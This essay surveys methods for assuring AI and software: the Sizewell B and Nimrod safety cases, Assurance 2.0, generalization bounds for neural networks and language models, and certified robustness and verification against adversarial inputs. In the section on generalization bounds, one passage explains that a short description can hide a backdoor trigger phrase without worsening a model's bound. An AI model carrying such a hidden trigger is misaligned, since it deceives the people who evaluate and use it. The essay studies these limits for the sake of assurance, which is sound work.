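In October 1991, an energy minister told Parliament that inspectors would not let the operator use Sizewell B's protection software without an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard. Since normal methods of calculating reliability don't work for software, the inspectors had developed a "special case procedure". *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes this procedure from the regulator's side. It required several kinds of evidence, or "legs", so that a weakness in one would not invalidate the whole case.

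One leg concerned how the developers had produced the software, including the standards they followed and how they traced each requirement into the code. Another was an independent examination of the finished product. People reviewed the code, tools analysed it without running it, and engineers checked that the machine code in the computers matched the source code. They also ran the system on randomly generated sequences of plant conditions. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, quotes 250 person-years of work for about 100,000 lines of code, or about two lines per person per working day.

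In 1991, the inspectors judged that software meeting every element of the procedure could support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. They did not think anyone could demonstrate one in 100,000 with the available techniques, partly because formal methods were not yet mature enough for industrial use. Testing could not easily demonstrate it either, because each test took about five minutes. For 99% confidence, one test rig would need 16 days to show one in 1,000, 160 days for one in 10,000 and more than four years for one in 100,000.

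Settling for one in 1,000 after aiming for one in 10,000 was a smaller concession than it may seem. The inspectors wanted a margin between what a case demonstrates and what the plant needs, and the same evidence gives more confidence in a weaker claim.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the best justifiable claim for any single computer-based safety system, according to its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The guidance allows for a stronger claim if techniques improve. If a system lacks a robust justification, ONR accepts only the claim that it fails on about three demands in ten. Meanwhile, requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the design proposed for Britain's next reactors needed protection that fails at most once in a billion demands, 100 times less often than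 Sizewell B's.

The age of the safety case is also a problem. In a periodic review of Sizewell B, ONR (2025) accepted the work in 12 of 15 areas, including all the engineering, but found that the operator had not re-examined parts of the case as thoroughly as good practice required.

Much of this evidence depended on reading code. The Advisory Committee recommended against neural networks in high-integrity systems because their behaviour could be unpredictable and hard to validate. A structured argument can combine many kinds of evidence, but it can't replace evidence from reading code, which Sizewell B relied on most. No one can yet read a large network's weights the way people read code.

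### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, now advocate a stricter form called Assurance 2.0. Many safety cases contain steps in which the supporting claims only make the conclusion likely. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer steps in which the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are, and they require an explicit reason why the conclusion follows. In the tank example, that reason was the list of ways the level could leave its range.

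Reviewers then look for defeaters. One of them might notice that the water main could fail, and the level would then drop even with the pump running. The hospital could show that this can't happen, change the design, or add a claim with its own evidence, such as a contract for water deliveries by lorry. If some doubt remains, the assessors have to decide explicitly that the risk is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when all known doubts are resolved and the assessors are confident that no new information would change their decision.

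The numbers matter only after that. Before anyone thought of the water main, the doubts about the tank correctly added up to 4.1%. But the argument was unsound because it left out a way for the taps to run dry, and no calculation based on the three listed claims could have exposed this. In slides on the method, Bloomfield (2024) recommends using a conservative sum of doubts to explore trade-offs, not to reach a verdict. The evaluators give the verdict themselves, in a signed statement that they judge the system safe or unsafe.

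This standard is demanding, but a careless team can meet the "no known doubt" condition more easily than a careful one because it will know of fewer doubts. The requirement that new information should be unlikely to change the decision is meant to prevent this, but judging whether a team has met it takes as much expertise as finding the doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same thinking to guaranteed safe AI. They treat it as an exception among AI safety proposals, most of which rely on weak evidence such as red teaming. But they argue that its world model, specification and verifier correspond to only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system. The proposal doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis, checking that the requirements cover all the hazards, or the overall safety case, which they consider the most difficult steps and the most likely to go wrong. For instance,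 a proof about the tank's water level doesn't protect against legionella, a bacterium that can grow in stagnant water, and a specification can't cover legionella until someone identifies it as a hazard.

### Confidence numbers for whole arguments

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate how much confidence an argument justifies. Some use Bayesian networks, which represent how the truth of one claim affects the probability of another. Others use theories of evidence that let an assessor assign some belief to neither a claim nor its negation. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA report that they published as a journal article the next year.

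Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents had rarely tested the methods in experiments or on historical cases, and usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway changed the details of such examples and found that the methods could then give implausible answers.

For example, suppose a method averages the confidence in each claim, and the assessors are 99.9% confident in the proof about the tank, 98% confident in the pump, but only 30% confident about demand. The average is 76%. Yet the argument needs all three claims, so it can't justify more than 30% confidence. Adding up the doubts avoids this error because the 70% doubt about demand makes the total at least 70%, though the total is still only as reliable as the assessors' estimates.

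### Arguing for a conclusion already assumed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper on certification that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

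The clearest example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry. BAE Systems, which made the Nimrod, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for it only a year or two earlier.

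Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The aircraft had flown for more than 30 years, and the people involved generally assumed it was safe, so the case became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed over its work, about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. The defence company QinetiQ, an independent adviser, did not prevent these failures.

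Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was done badly and did not follow the method. The consultancy NCC Group (2024) defines an assurance case as an argument that a system is adequately dependable "(or not)", so whoever writes one should be open to either answer. Assurance 2.0 goes further and makes the search for defeaters part of the work. By its standard, a case with 40% of its hazards open would have failed, whatever else it contained. The Nimrod's case also came more than three decades after the aircraft entered service, while Feakins and colleagues say a safety case should grow out of hazard analysis from the start of a design, when engineers can still change the system cheaply.

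These replies are reasonable, but they depend on people who want to find problems and have the power to act on them. At Sizewell B, the inspectors could withhold permission to run the software, and the independent reviewers put in effort comparable to the developer's. The Nimrod was already flying when its safety case was written, and the customer wanted the paperwork finished. A developer that writes its own case and chooses its own reviewers is in a situation closer to the Nimrod's, even if it uses a good notation and lists some defeaters.

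Haddon-Cave also proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases", written by the people who run the system and easy for them to understand. He intended the new name to direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Leveson complained that most papers about them offered opinions or writing instructions, with hardly any data on results. Since Piper Alpha in 1988, no accident on a British offshore installation has killed nearly as many people, but the inquiry that recommended safety cases also led to a new regulator and changes in equipment, so it is hard to isolate the effect of safety cases. Aviation software has an excellent record under rules that prescribe a process and don't require a safety case. Feakins and colleagues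 note that proposals to use safety cases for frontier AI rest on their use in other industries. That use shows that many regulators find safety cases useful, but it doesn't show that they prevent accidents.

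## Can generalization bounds be made tight enough to use?

A generalization bound can put an upper limit on a model's error on new data using only its performance on the training data. The bound has to allow for the chance that the model may have memorised its training examples. For neural networks, this allowance used to be so large that the bounds were vacuous. Much tighter bounds now exist, even for some language models, but developers usually have to alter the model to get them.

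### Why counting capacity fails

Classical bounds depend on a model's capacity, which is roughly how many different labellings of the data its architecture could fit. One common measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples the architecture can fit however they are labelled. If an architecture can fit only a few labellings and the real one is among them, the model has probably found a genuine pattern.

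In an experiment published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary deep networks on the result. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly.

A network that has memorised random labels for images in ten classes makes no errors on its training images but is wrong about 90% of the time on new ones, because there was nothing to learn. A capacity bound adds the same margin to the training error of every network with that architecture, whatever labels it learned from, so the margin has to be at least 90 percentage points. With real labels, the same architecture might be wrong on only 1% of new images, but no capacity bound could guarantee an error below 90%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that a flexible network has some weight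 settings that fit the training data but get the test data wrong, and others that get both right. Capacity is a property of the architecture, so it is the same for both kinds of setting.

In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter showed that a classical bound can remain nearly vacuous even when it covers only the networks that training actually produces. They constructed cases in which training reliably finds a network with low error on new data, but for each such network there is another dataset, just as typical as the real one, on which it gets nearly everything wrong. A classical bound has to hold for all of these networks at once on almost every dataset, so it must be loose enough to cover the gap between these two error rates.

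### Bounds based on description length

Compression bounds avoid the problem by giving each network its own margin. The developer fixes a coding scheme before seeing the data, and the margin depends on how many bits it takes to describe the trained network. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use a version that comes to this, apart from a factor for models that sample their answers:

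true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m], with probability at least 1 − δ

Here C is the length of the description in bits and m is the number of independent training examples.

For a single network chosen in advance, the chance that its error on m training examples understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). With 10,000 examples, a margin of 1.2 points is enough for 95% confidence. But a developer who can pick any network with a 100-bit description has 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, about 10³⁰, and some of them may fit the training data by luck. To keep the total chance of a wrong limit below 5%, the chance for each candidate has to be below 5% divided by 10³⁰.

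A margin of 6.4 points is enough because the chance falls so quickly as the margin grows. In the formula, the 100 bits add 100 × ln 2, or 69, to the numerator. The confidence level adds 3.7, and the remaining 9 lets the developer choose the description's length after seeing the data.

| Length of the description | Margin with 10,000 examples, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 bits | 18.9 points |
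| 33,000 bits | 107 points |
| 7 billion weights of 16 bits each | 197,000 points |

The third row is roughly the space needed to store 10,000 random labels from ten classes, since each label takes 3.3 bits and random labels can't be compressed. A network that has memorised them therefore gets a vacuous bound, as it should. The margin in the last row is about 2,000 times 100%, so storing a modern model in the ordinary way gives no useful bound. The developer can reduce the margin by starting from an existing model that doesn't depend on the training examples, because then only the changes to it have to be described. More examples also reduce the margin, because it depends mainly on the number of bits per example.

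Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds for digit recognition, the first non-vacuous ones for deep networks, came from a related method called PAC-Bayes. It bounds the average error of a whole distribution of networks. The developer chooses one distribution over the weights before seeing the data, P, and another after training, Q, which is usually the trained weights plus random noise. A standard version is:

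average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m]

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P, and it plays the same role as the number of bits. If a network works almost as well with noise added to its weights, the weights don't need to be precise, so the divergence can be small. Dziugaite and Roy reached 16–22% by searching for the distribution that made the bound lowest. However, the bound covers a network that draws new random weights for each prediction, and deployed networks normally have fixed weights.

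### Bounds for language models

A compression bound requires independent examples. The words in a document are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one example. They trained a 124-million-weight model with the GPT-2 small architecture on web pages containing 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) but far fewer documents. To keep the model's description short, they trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random transformation expanded into changes to the weights.

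The model's top guess for the next token is provably wrong at most 96.41% of the time. Random guessing among some 50,000 tokens would be wrong 99.99% of the time, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. The bound on how often the right token is missing from the model's top 100 guesses is 58.34%, compared with 99.80% for random guessing.

This model is too poor to be useful. It often produces ungrammatical text, and on held-out text it typically gives the correct next token a probability about 70 times lower than a normally trained GPT-2 does. For the normally trained model, the bound on the error rate of the top guess was 100%.

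Later that year, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to count every token as an example. Its bounds hold the passages in the training data fixed and cover how well the model would predict the next token if that token were drawn again. This raises the number of examples to 1.2 trillion, so the model's description can be much longer. The paper gives bounds for Meta's Llama-2 models without retraining them, using public versions that store each weight in about two bits. The top guess is wrong at most 47.50% of the time for the model with 7 billion weights, and at most 58.26% for the one with 70 billion.

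The larger model predicts text better but has the worse bound, because the margin in the formula grows with the number of bits needed to store the weights. Seven billion weights at two bits each take 14 billion bits, or about one bit per hundred tokens. That is close to the ratio in the first row of the table, and the margin is again about 6 points. With ten times as many bits, the margin is about 20 points.

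These models are much closer to what people use, but most people use the chat versions, for which Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds, and many use versions with more than two bits per weight. The guarantee is also narrow. If a training document contains the words "The patient should take", the bound covers new continuations of that passage, but not the answer to a question that no training document contains.

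The paper defends bounding this quantity on the grounds that it correlates closely with performance on other tasks, at 97.9% or more across GPT-2 models of different sizes. That makes it a reasonable indicator, but the proof doesn't cover the correlation, which was observed in only a few models. The restriction matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from known antibodies and ask a model to suggest changes. For a small model of antibody sequences, the bound on the error rate of the top guess was 19.40%, against 96.56% for random guessing.

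Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the token-level bound further. When a model's losses vary little from token to token, much of the gap between the bound and the training loss shrinks in proportion to the model's bits per training token, rather than to the square root of that number. In their worked example, a model with 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight has a bound about 1.8 nats above its training loss of about 2, while random guessing has a loss of about 11. Nats are logarithmic, so a loss 1.8 nats higher means the correct token typically gets one-sixth the probability.

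The bounds computed for Pythia, a family of research models, improve as the models get larger. The largest, with 12 billion weights, was left out because it did not work properly after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. Here too, the certified model differs from the one people run. The proof requires a limit on how bad a single prediction can be, so random guesses are mixed into the model's output. In the worked example, about one token in ten would be random.

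Zhu and colleagues come closer to a useful guarantee, because they bound accuracy on whole tasks. They study models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They first trained a "teacher" in the usual way from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, but describing how its weights had changed took far too many bits. So they trained a "student" to imitate the teacher while adjusting very few numbers, and then rounded each number to one of five values.

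The student's changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In each of four subject areas, with between 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence an accuracy within 6–11 points of the student's measured accuracy. This guaranteed accuracy is 9–51 points above the accuracy of the original Qwen model, which shows that the student learned something that carries over to new problems.

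A company could deploy this student, but would choose the teacher if it didn't need a certificate. In three of the four areas, imitation and rounding lowered accuracy by 6–11 points before the bound's margin was subtracted. The measured accuracy also appears to come from a sample of the training problems, in which case the 6–11 point gap reflects the size of the margin more than any comparison with new problems. The theorem also requires the original Qwen model to be independent of the training problems, but many of these come from public collections that Qwen's developers may have used too.

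Another option is to leave the model unchanged and bound the error of the prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that makes Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. The description now covers only the prompt, and it is short if a language model assigns the prompt a high probability. "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits, given a sentence that introduces the task. At 90% confidence, the bound on its error is 46.8%, while its error on test data was 11.2%. A longer prompt, which the search had tuned for accuracy alone, takes 120 bits and gets a vacuous bound of 163%. The guarantee applies to the exact system people would use, but with at most 160 labelled examples it is only slightly better than the 50% error of random guessing.

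### Compared with a test set

A held-out test set usually gives a tighter bound, because the network can't have memorised examples it wasn't trained on. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports a certified error of 9.35% for a digit-recognition network that misclassified 1.00% of 10,000 held-out images. The binomial bound from those images is about 1.2% at 95% confidence.

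The 9.35% certificate also appears to be invalid. It is the training error plus 8.70 points, and the paper adds the same 8.70 points for all six networks. A network that had memorised random labels would therefore get a certificate of about 9% while being wrong 90% of the time. The proof requires a divergence calculated over arbitrarily fine divisions of the data, but the published figure uses only 256 cells, which can greatly underestimate the divergence.

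Bazinet and colleagues certified the same unmodified networks in several ways, so their results allow a sounder comparison. Most of their bounds use a simpler stand-in network and a limit on how often it disagrees with the real one. The table shows their results at 99% confidence for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The second row shows the binomial formula's result, assuming the networks make their average number of errors on the usual 10,000 test images.

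| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Binomial bound from the test set | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Stand-in trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Stand-in with a compression bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Stand-in with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Bound based on the size of the weights, with no stand-in | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |

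Even the bounds in the compression and PAC-Bayes rows are tight in large part because of a kind of testing. Bazinet and colleagues first trained each stand-in on 20–70% of the training data, and the bound counted only what the stand-in learned from the rest. When a stand-in learns almost nothing from the remaining data, that data is in effect a test set. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes stand-in had a divergence of 1.6, or about two bits, and the best compression bound came from a stand-in that improved only marginally, if at all, after the first stage.

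Held-out data would also help Zhu and colleagues. They note that the description-length term disappears when the labelled examples are independent of the model. They estimated the student's accuracy on 4,096 training problems. The same number of fresh problems would give a margin of about 2 percentage points, for the teacher as well as the student.

With a training-data bound, the developer can train on every labelled example, which helps most when examples are scarce. In the hate-speech task, though, holding back half of the 160 examples would probably still have been better, since an 11% error on 80 examples gives a limit of about 23% at 90% confidence.

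The bound also holds for every candidate network at once, so the developer can compare thousands of them and keep the best. A test set's guarantee covers only a model that the developer chose without looking at the test results. Suppose a developer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, checking the same 10,000 test examples each time. The process could end with any of 2¹⁰⁰ models, so the safe margin rises from 1.2 points to about 6, just as for a 100-bit description. In this respect, a heavily reused test set is no better than a training set. If the developer can get a fresh test set, the margin returns to 1.2 points.

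Finally, a compression bound gives a reason why a network generalizes. If a network has a short description and still fits its training data, it must have found patterns and not just memorized the examples. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences and rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models forgot random sequences much sooner than sequences generated by a simple rule. This explanation is more informative than a test score for a scientist studying generalization, but a regulator who has a good test score doesn't need it.

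One of Bazinet and colleagues' methods bounds how often two models disagree, which is useful even when neither model has a non-vacuous bound on its own error. They compared language models that classify product reviews with versions whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits. Using only unlabelled reviews, they showed that the best 4-bit versions disagree with the originals on at most about 2% of new reviews. A company that tests one version of a model and deploys a compressed one could use such a limit to apply its test results to the deployed version, allowing for an error rate up to about 2 percentage points higher.

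### Measures that change when performance doesn't

Researchers also use these formulas as measures of generalization, hoping that a network with a lower value generalizes better, even if the value is far above 100%. Zhang and Louis (2025) tested this in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* by changing small details of training that hardly affect a network's error.

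One of their measures was the path norm, which combines the weights along all the routes from a network's input to its output. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. With one common training algorithm, the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With another popular algorithm, it was about 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction as the sets grew. Making the second algorithm's steps ten times smaller brought the norm back to between 100,000 and a million. The error on test images barely changed throughout.

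The path norm also kept changing after the network had learned all its training examples. It fell slowly with one algorithm and rose about a hundredfold with the other. Zhang and Louis proved that, for networks that automatically rescale their internal signals, two ways of training can produce exactly the same predictions at every step while the weights grow enormously in one of them. A developer could therefore make a measure based on the size of the weights much worse or better without changing any output, so a regulator would learn very little from whether a network met a threshold for such a measure.

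Some PAC-Bayes measures are steadier but do not reflect how hard a dataset is. One gave nearly identical values for MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, although these datasets are increasingly hard for networks to classify. Zhang and Louis also examined the tight compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published for image networks in 2022. The part of the bound that depends on the network's description hardly changed with the dataset or the number of training examples. Much of the rest was the compressed network's training error, which was high even though the original networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound may reflect how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalizes.

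A better measure estimates how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. It ranked the datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error as the training sets grew. But it relies on an approximation that treats networks as infinitely wide, and it ignores the training algorithm, so it can't show when a bad choice of algorithm does harm.

Some researchers would reply that a measure should respond to the training algorithm, because the algorithm affects which network the developer ends up with. Zhang and Louis agree when the predictions change, and object only when the measure changes a lot but the predictions don't. Such a change doesn't make a valid bound false. If a bound goes from 20% to 40% after a harmless change in training, both limits can be correct.

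### What a tight bound leaves out

Even a perfectly tight bound covers only new data from the same source as the training data. Zhu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and note that handling a different source requires labelled examples from it. A developer who has such examples can simply test the model on them. Zhu and colleagues also exclude tools and websites whose behaviour changes between training and use, which many AI agents depend on.

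The bound also limits an average. One of the four subject areas is writing database queries, where a query that returns the wrong result counts as one error however much damage it does. If one query in 10,000 deleted a company's customer records, the accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, which is hundreds of times smaller than the margin.

A developer could count only dangerous answers as errors and bound their rate directly. If the model gives no dangerous answers on its training examples, the reasoning behind the rule of three still applies, but the bound has to cover every model with a description of the same length. For a 100-bit description, the 3 in the rule becomes about 82. To show a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence, the developer would need 82 million training examples without a dangerous answer, compared with 3 million held-out tests. For changes that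 take 5,000 bits to describe, the developer would need about 3.5 billion training examples.

A short description doesn't rule out a backdoor. A hundred bits can encode a 12-character trigger phrase. If the phrase never appears in the training data, a model with the backdoor has the same training error as one without it, and its generalization bound is nearly as tight.

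## Can robustness to changed inputs be certified at useful scale?

A network can do well on ordinary photographs and still fail on copies that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Certified robustness is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers can now certify some networks with billions of parameters, but only for small changes, and these networks are less accurate than ordinary ones.

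### Attacks and certificates

An attack is a search for a small change that makes the network give the wrong label. Like other tests, it can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A verifier, by contrast, can prove that the network is robust on a given image, but if it finds no proof, the network may still be robust.

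The share of test images that a network labels correctly even under attack is therefore an upper bound on its robustness, and the share with certificates is a lower bound. The gap between them is the share of images whose robustness is unknown.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured both figures for small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The two networks below have the same design but were trained differently. An attacker may change each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

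| | Trained on attacked images | Trained to be easy to certify |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged digits | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Correct under attack | 84.1% | 86.6% |
| Certified by exact search, with a one-hour limit | 65.6% | 85.6% |
| Certified by the best layer-by-layer method | 38.4% | 82.8% |
| Certified by a fast approximation | 28.7% | 81.7% |

The two networks are about equally accurate under attack, but with the fast method the gap is 55 percentage points for the first and 5 for the second. Exact search shows that the first network is robust on at least 65.6% of the digits, so much of its gap came from the fast method. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from the network, the verifier or both.

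### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest way to certify a network is to replace every number in the calculation with a range. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and we want the range of x − x. The method finds the minimum by subtracting the highest value of x from the lowest, 0 − 1 = −1, and the maximum by subtracting the lowest from the highest, 1 − 0 = 1. The resulting range, [−1, 1], is sound because it contains the true value, which is always 0. But it is loose because the method treats the two copies of x as if they could differ.

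The same thing happens in a network. Take one with a single input x, which is normally 0 but which an attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The first layer has two units, a and b. Each is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The second layer combines them into a score:

a = ReLU(2x), b = ReLU(x)

score = a − b + 0.4

The label stays the same as long as the score is positive. Since 2x is between −2 and 2, a is between 0 and 2. Similarly, b is between 0 and 1. The score is therefore between 0 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.6 and 2 − 0 + 0.4 = 2.4. Because the lower bound is negative, these bounds do not certify that the label stays the same.

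But this network is robust. If x is negative or zero, both units output 0 and the score is 0.4. If x is positive, the score is 2x − x + 0.4, or x + 0.4. A score of −0.6 would need both a = 0 and b = 1, which is impossible because a and b depend on the same x. In a deep network, the looseness builds up across layers, like the worst-case errors that grew 16-fold per layer.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods in this family "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. One reason is that developers can include the intervals in training, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals tight.

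### Tighter relaxations and their limit

A better method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least 0, at least x, and at most (x + 1)/2, which is the straight line joining its two end points. These three lines form a triangle that contains every possible value of b. In the same way, a is at least 0 and at least 2x. So:

score ≥ max(0, 2x) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.4

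The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0, where it is −0.1. This bound is closer to the true minimum of 0.4 than −0.6 was, but it still gives no certificate. At x = 0, the triangle allows b to be as high as 0.5, when its true value is 0.

A convex relaxation encloses all the network's possible outputs in a simpler shape, whose lowest score a computer can find efficiently. Salman and colleagues showed that many published verifiers were versions of one scheme, which relaxes each layer's nonlinear step separately, and that none of them could do better than the scheme's best possible version. They then computed that version on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time.

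The method was only slightly better than the fast approximation. For digit-recognition networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the smallest change an attack needed was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change the method could prove harmless. Further work on the same scheme could not have closed this gap.

The limit doesn't apply to methods outside the scheme. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a tighter relaxation for single units, and a fast algorithm based on it certified more than the best possible method within the scheme. Splitting the problem into cases also avoids the limit.

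### Exact search and how hard it is

In the example, two cases are enough. For x between −1 and 0, both units are off and the score is exactly 0.4. For x between 0 and 1, both are on and the score is at least 0.4. Each case involves only straight lines, so the analysis loses no precision and certifies the network.

The best verifiers try a relaxation, split a unit into its on and off cases if that fails, and repeat. With unlimited time, they would always find either a proof or a counterexample. But n units that could each be on or off produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

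There is a theoretical reason to expect verification to be slow on some networks. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a list of simple true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Any such list can be rewritten as a small ReLU network, so that a verifier's answer about the network also solves the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast, which would prove that P = NP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is this hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

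Some papers also derived minimum running times from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. On this assumption, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) ruled out a large class of faster algorithms, even for approximating the smallest harmful change. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) derived similar limits for networks with few inputs or few layers. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated refutations of the hypothesis, so these minimum running times are no longer supported. The link to P = NP does not depend on the hypothesis, so an exact verifier that is fast for all networks remains unlikely, though it is now less clear how fast one could be.

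These results concern the hardest networks, and a developer needs to verify only one.

### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 verifiers, run on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines relaxations with case-splitting on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, including 100 random 3-SAT puzzles written as networks, and gave one wrong answer. The runner-up, which a two-person team built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

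The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties set for this network, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. On two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each. Language models also use the transformer design. The organisers had removed the easy cases from the transformer test, but the contrast still suggests that a network's design can matter more than its size.

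The verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties. These counted under the scoring rules because nobody had produced a counterexample. But the test's designers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the test may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tests, so 123 is the safer figure. Rounding errors can invalidate certificates too. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

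They also give recent results for networks trained to be certifiable. The winning verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Adding the images on which it ran out of time to the certified ones gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have:

| Images, and allowed change to each pixel value | Correct on unchanged images | Certified | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
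| CIFAR-10, 2 levels out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| The same, with a wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object), 1 level out of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |

The wider network in the second row could be more or less robust than the narrower one, and nobody can tell which without a better verifier. In the third row, the gap is only about one point, and a perfect verifier would hardly help because the network actually fails on most images. It also misclassifies 43% of unchanged photographs, compared with about 6% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Bazinet and colleagues tested.

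Better training is raising these figures slowly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on these two image sets by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

### Networks built to be certified

A developer can also design the network so that certification is easy. Suppose moving the input by a distance d can never change the score by more than K × d. A score of s then can't reach zero unless the input moves by at least s/K. K is called the Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network. In an ordinary network, this bound is far too loose. With 32 layers that could each double a change, K would be more than 4 billion.

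In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations and shifts. Each layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does the whole network at any depth. Certifying an image takes little more computation than running the network once.

They trained versions with 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. For a distance of 0.14, the larger model's certified accuracy is 41.2%, and it labels 57.0% of unchanged images correctly. A version trained for a distance of 1 has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and labels 41.0% of unchanged images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a model with 512 million parameters is correct on 92.7% of unchanged images and certified on 81.7% at a distance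 of 0.14, so the loss of accuracy can be small when the task is easy and the change is tiny.

These results show that the number of parameters is no longer the main obstacle. But the method requires training a new network with a special design, so it can't certify an existing model. It also leaves out attention, the central operation in transformers, because nobody has a simple way to limit how fast attention's output changes as its input changes.

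### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They add random noise to an image many times, run the network on each noisy copy and take the most common label. This vote is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to the vote and not to the original network. If the winning label has a probability p of more than one half, the vote can't change within a distance of:

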